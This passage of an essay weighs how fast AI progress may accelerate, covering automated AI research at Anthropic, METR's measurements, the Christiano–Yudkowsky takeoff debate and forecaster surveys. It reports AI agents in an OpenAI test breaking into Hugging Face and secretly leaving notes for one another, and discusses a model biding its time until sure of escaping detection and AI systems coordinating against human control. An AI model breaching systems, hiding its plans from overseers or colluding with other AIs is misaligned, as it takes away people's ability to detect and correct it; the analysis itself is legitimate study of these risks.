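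Forethought replies that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. AI systems doing the research could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training runs that last months would slow the loop too, but a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

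These replies show how research could continue with a fixed supply of chips, but not how fast it would go. Forethought accepts that the limit matters and lowers its range for *r* to between 0.5 and 2, which still includes the threshold of 1. Direct evidence is scarce. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how far researchers' labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive. In practice, the supply of chips isn't fixed. It has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more.

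### How much of the research AI does now

The best-known measure of automated research comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that, as of August, its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work with no human in the loop. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Over 90 per cent of the August work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

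Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to its staff's. Even accurate figures would measure only how Anthropic divides up the work. A company could give a quarter of its research to AI without getting better models any sooner, if that quarter wasn't what had been slowing it down.

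Other self-reported figures have the same weakness. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). The first figure counts output of uncertain value, and the second is a cost. A study by Anthropic and outside researchers found that engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes the study's warning that more code isn't necessarily better code.

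The same study found that some of the extra speed is lost in waiting for people. AI agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for instructions, feedback or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. By this rule, if AI did four-fifths of the work instantly, the whole job would go only five times as fast, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old speed.

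AI working alone has made only small improvements to training methods. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. METR, the group that measures time horizons, gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that the models made only small gains. That version was already hard for people to improve, however. METR estimates that they needed about 16 hours of work for each further one per cent gain, mostly spent on ideas that failed.

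Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent doing research to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches will clear them quickly, and then the harvest depends on people with ladders again. A taller robot brings another burst of progress. In this model, research speeds up in spurts, and whether the spurts merge depends on how quickly AI agents become more capable.

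### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves with more research, how much better software raises a model's capability, and how much the extra capability adds to research. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

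For the first, which is close to Forethought's *r*, they use a value of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a model's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more research per point, or slightly more with compounding.

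The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. The true figure may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is too high and because research needs more than labour.

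But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

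For a newer study, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to staff and to unreleased models' results. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports the main findings in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and says that growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

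This is much better evidence than the share of work that Claude leads, because it concerns how quickly the models improve. It also shows how misleading impressions can be. In informal polls in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR had already warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such surveys are hard to calibrate and that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. Researchers at Anthropic were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

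The study has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Epoch AI's index of the best models from all companies, described in the last section, showed no change in pace up to September 2026. Anthropic may have sped up even if the whole field did not, or the two indexes may measure different things.

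Doubling the pace of progress would shorten the transition whether or not AI can keep speeding up its own development. But one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. Anthropic was still adding chips and staff, so the study can't show what would happen if AI had to drive progress alone.

### Would the gains carry over to modelling people?

AI could speed up its own development with only a narrow set of skills. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI research needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and a system's other abilities don't affect whether progress accelerates. They think faster progress in easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than faster progress in all areas.

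Judgements about people are harder to check, and faster research doesn't remove the wait for outcomes. If a company trains a model to predict how three-month negotiations will end, it can check the forecasts and revise its method only four times a year, however fast its researchers think. Running a thousand negotiations at once would make each round more informative without adding any rounds.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Reed thinks that a system needs a source of problems to become good at solving them, and that the only such source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. The essay concludes that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. This conclusion seems too strong for adversaries in software, since a company can simulate those contests as often as it likes. The argument is more convincing for human adversaries,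 because nobody can look up afterwards what they believed.

AI researchers could try to avoid the problem by writing artificial opponents with known beliefs, which would let them score every forecast immediately. The hide-and-seek experiments did this on a small scale. But training helped mainly against opponents like those used in training, and people differ from one another more than those programs did.

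There seems to be no direct evidence on whether automated research has made any model better at working out what people believe or intend. Anthropic's index can't provide any, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Faster improvement in persuasion wouldn't be evidence either, since language models can persuade people without understanding them.

The most likely route from one kind of progress to the other is a better method of learning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Slow feedback would then matter much less. A burglar can learn from one narrow escape that a guard has changed his round, and a machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need a million practice attempts.

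## Reasons to expect a gradual transition

Someone can accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still expect the wider change to be gradual. Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world within a few years, but without a sudden jump. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the transformation to take decades, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology.

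The difference would affect how long the warehouse owners in the first section have to improve their locks. If Christiano is right, they will see intruder programs that last an hour before any that last all night, but perhaps only months before. If AI spread among burglars as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread among businesses, the owners would have years.

### A slightly worse version comes first

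Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that changes the world almost as much. His argument relies partly on competition. If investors would pay to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much for one that could only transform it, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. With so much money at stake, developers probably won't wait long to make a large improvement once it is possible.

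Christiano also made a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano therefore expects several years of growth at nearly seven times the normal rate before growth gets any faster. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

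Smooth progress could still fail this test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online post, points out that AI might improve steadily and yet have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms it. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* worked through a simple case in which AI can do any work that people can and its output triples every year. The calculation extends easily to other rates. If human output stays at 1 and AI output, *x*, grows *g*-fold a year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when

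*gx* + 1 = 2(*x* + 1), so *x* = 1/(*g* − 2)

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Christiano's test requires the last column to reach 100 per cent. Tripling falls two points short, but it passes because ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. Fivefold growth fails, even though AI output follows a smooth curve. A failed test would therefore show that AI's effect on the economy had grown very quickly, but not that the technology had jumped.

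### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat, which Yudkowsky began by responding to it almost paragraph by paragraph. He agreed that an extremely capable AI would have weaker predecessors, but thought they would have much less effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which affected no one an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, although it was almost able to do so. He also knew of no earlier company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. His third example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, which contained little that was new but played far better than one would have predicted from the trend in Go programs.

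Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that either side can find examples like these. Christiano can point to chess programs, ships and computers, which all improved gradually. Counting cases systematically is fairer than picking examples, and AI Impacts' survey of the history of technology supports Christiano's view, since it found few very large jumps. But such jumps do happen, and Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument.

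One of Yudkowsky's objections applies especially to adversaries. He argues that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean would do nothing suspicious, while one that was sure of hiding everything would act. A burglar can face a similar choice. Suppose a robbery is worth 1 to him and going to prison is worth −50. With a 95 per cent chance of getting away, he can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 from a robbery, so he stays at home. With a 99 per cent chance, he can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so he commits the robbery. The guard sees no burglaries until the burglar's chance of escape passes 98 per cent, and then may see one every night.

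AI agents haven't behaved like this burglar so far. Those that broke into Hugging Face rarely considered whether people would notice, and they left a long trail. This is only mild evidence that clumsy attempts come before skilful ones, because a system biding its time would leave the same record as one with no such plans.

Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect early warnings, but it doesn't show that people would make good use of them, and Yudkowsky also doubted that they would. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his doubt, since OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents leaving notes for one another about two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

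Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AI ended the world, because regulation would keep weaker systems from having much effect. He thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Ordinary growth figures are therefore consistent with his view, and it is too early for them to count as evidence against Christiano's.

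The technology's development since 2021 is more informative. Yudkowsky complained that nobody could describe the intermediate AI that Christiano's forecast needed, one general enough to double the world economy over four years but unable to build a much better AI first. The leading models of 2026 are plausible candidates. They do useful work in many fields and a growing share of AI research, but none of the research that Anthropic measured in August was fully autonomous. They haven't yet had the economic effect Christiano predicted.

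### From the laboratory to the world

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call AI "normal" in the sense that they expect it to have profound effects but to spread as electricity and the internet did. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a new method, companies turn it into products, a few people begin to use them, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each stage takes time, and a better method shortens only part of the process.

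Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when there is a breakthrough. For the same reason, benchmark scores can't do much to confirm or refute the forecast.

Much of their evidence concerns safety and institutions. They found about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, which helps to explain why hospitals are cautious. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

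Those who expect a gradual transition also think that systems have to learn from real-world experience. AlphaZero mastered board games in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the consequences of errors affect which products succeed. Narayanan finds AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents, partly because a research assistant only writes a report, whereas a shopping agent's mistakes cost money.

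AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. AI Futures also thinks that the world could change quickly even if only a few groups adopt AI quickly, chiefly AI companies, governments and armed forces.

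Narayanan and Kapoor reply that how much people use AI matters as well as how many use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI Futures largely accepts these figures but considers hours a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

AI Futures observes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. If people can learn that quickly, self-driving cars must have been slow because they learned inefficiently, and AI Futures sees no reason why future systems couldn't learn as efficiently as people or more so. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent learning how people and objects move. But it does show that a limit may not last if it comes from how efficiently a system learns.

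### How the "normal technology" view has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this, because it happened during a test and nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. If a test counts as deployment when the agents can reach the internet, then deployment can begin before customers, regulators or institutions have had a chance to slow it down.

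The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Its case for safety depends on whether defenders can keep up. The forecast that adoption will take decades therefore applies to jobs and productivity, and is no reason for the warehouse owners to worry less about burglars.

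Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to Narayanan. She said that replacing every last job takes a long time because the most cautious adopters delay it, but she worries about where the first explosive consequences will occur. Harmful uses may come early because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain them.

Narayanan said he would substantially change his views about how suddenly the rest of the world might feel the effects if outsiders could see AI systems inside AI companies leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 per cent of its research work in August 2026 is a step towards such evidence, although people still supervised that work and the figure doesn't cover purchasing or moving money.

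He also said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. The evidence on this is weaker. Self-play has improved language models' general reasoning, but models that were already extensively trained gained only a point or two.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks that involve modelling people: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

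The forecasting prediction still held as of early 2026. Researchers often measure forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081.

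In a forecasting tournament in spring 2026, a program using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, but only 33rd among the 54 most active. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest models of 2026, so the prediction may not hold for much longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to reports that AI is about to overtake superforecasters and recommends combining AI with superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on superforecasters.

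The prediction about persuasion looks less certain. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat champion debaters at changing people's opinions of a policy, though that isn't the same as getting people to act against their interests. AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give away real money. That would refute the prediction if donating to charity goes against the donor's interests, but many donors would say it doesn't.

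### Opponents who adapt

A model of an adversary can go out of date because the adversary can react to being studied. A guard, for example, can change his round when he learns that someone is timing it. Engineers who study steel don't face this problem. This is a separate reason to expect slow progress in modelling adversaries, even if AI learns quickly in other fields.

How much a defender's adaptation slows an attacker depends on how fast the defender changes and how fast the attacker learns. Suppose a burglar needs seven nights to learn a guard's round. If the guard changes it every 30 nights, the burglar's timetable is useful for 23 of them. If the guard changes it every ten nights, the timetable is useful for three, and if he changes it every week, it is never useful. A burglar who could learn the round in one night would have 29, nine and six useful nights. Learning efficiently is therefore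 most valuable against opponents who change often, so the dispute about self-driving cars is relevant here too.

Each new defence for KataGo forced the attackers to keep working, but none gave the defender a lasting advantage.

Real conflicts also provide less data than games. A language model may have read about thousands of wars, lawsuits and negotiations, but written accounts often leave out what each side believed at the time, and the participants may have had reasons to lie about it. AI Futures suggests that an efficient learner could learn a lot from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day. But most people in those conversations aren't trying to defeat the chatbot, so what the learner found out about them might not apply to someone who is.

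Opponents can also adopt the same tools. Narayanan asked Cotra what it would mean for an AI to be good at running a company, since its rivals could use a copy of it. Cotra agreed that the standard would keep rising, and compared a similar problem to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone must keep running to stay in the same place. But she pointed out that people without AI advice would no longer be competitive, and that human chief executives might have to let AI make all their decisions. Evenly matched rivals could therefore both be losing control to AI.

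Kapoor and Narayanan find encouragement in the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find certain weaknesses better than people can. Defenders used these programs too, and had the advantage of deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier spread of the internet went less smoothly, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

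There is little direct evidence on whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Narayanan would like to see regular contests between automated attackers and defenders. The American defence research agency DARPA ran one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs had to defend systems within seconds. It ended in 2016, and he knew of no repeat. AISI's simulated company network can't settle the question because it had no defender.

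Two considerations weaken the case that adaptation will slow the transition. First, adaptation protects better against a second attack than a first, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. A burglar's timetable has to be right for only one night, and the agents at Hugging Face did most of their work before the company shut them out. Second, Cotra doubts that people can rely on some AI systems to restrain others, because the systems might coordinate against human control. Hundreds of the July agents cooperated, though nearly all of them ran on the same model.

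### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers for treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Melanie Mitchell repeated the objection in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*.

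Game-playing programs are evidence for Dreyfus's view. Libratus became superhuman at poker and KataGo at Go, but neither could do anything else, and making KataGo stronger at Go brings it no closer to understanding a contract.

Language models are a harder case for the critics. In 2021 even Yudkowsky, who expected general AI to arrive suddenly, described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought such systems memorised overlapping patterns and didn't yet generalise much beyond the subjects their data covered. Later models have learned unfamiliar games by experimenting and finished software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

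Developers had to add new kinds of training and better memory, so text prediction alone wasn't enough. But they added these to language models instead of starting again, roughly as one would expect if predicting text had been a real first step. Critics can still reply that it is easier to practise and check results in games and software than in most of life.

The fallacy remains a useful warning about particular skills, because gains in persuasion can be mistaken for progress towards understanding opponents. OpenAI's o3 persuaded people well but did no better than chance when it had to discover a target's values and knowledge by asking. Systems could become more persuasive for years without getting better at this.

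Even if Dreyfus and Mitchell are right about today's systems, their argument is a reason to expect general AI later, not more gradually. If current methods don't lead to general AI, nobody can tell from their progress when a method that does will be ready. Steven Byrnes expects a sudden change partly because he thinks general intelligence will come from a method that nobody has found yet.

### What forecasters expect

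The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey from April and May, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

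The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

These are forecasts of what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question after a reader noticed an error involving this kind of wording.

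AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and got very different answers to two similar questions. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. Estimates that change this much with the wording or the year can't be very precise.

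AI Futures expects much faster change. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it thought AI would enter a self-reinforcing loop of improvement within two to ten years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures reports that its timelines have shortened slightly. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone long before AI outperformed professionals in every occupation, so AI Futures and the expert panel disagree partly because they are forecasting different milestones.

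Much of the spread in forecasts of AI progress is real disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a single median date shows neither.

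Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. Experts now give a 35 per cent chance that it will be comparable to electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make. This is the single outcome they consider most likely, but they give another 35 per cent chance that AI will be more important than that, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

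The panel may have been too cautious about technical progress. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, slightly below both medians with more than seven months of the year remaining.

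The same experts thought AI would not manage eight-hour tasks until 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months, as AISI estimated, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months. METR has published no figure for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody knows whether the horizon has reached eight hours.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been less reliable than forecasts of its abilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at AI Futures, described what he expected AI to be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, and he has conceded this. They take this as a reason to prepare institutions for unforeseen effects instead of trying to predict each one.
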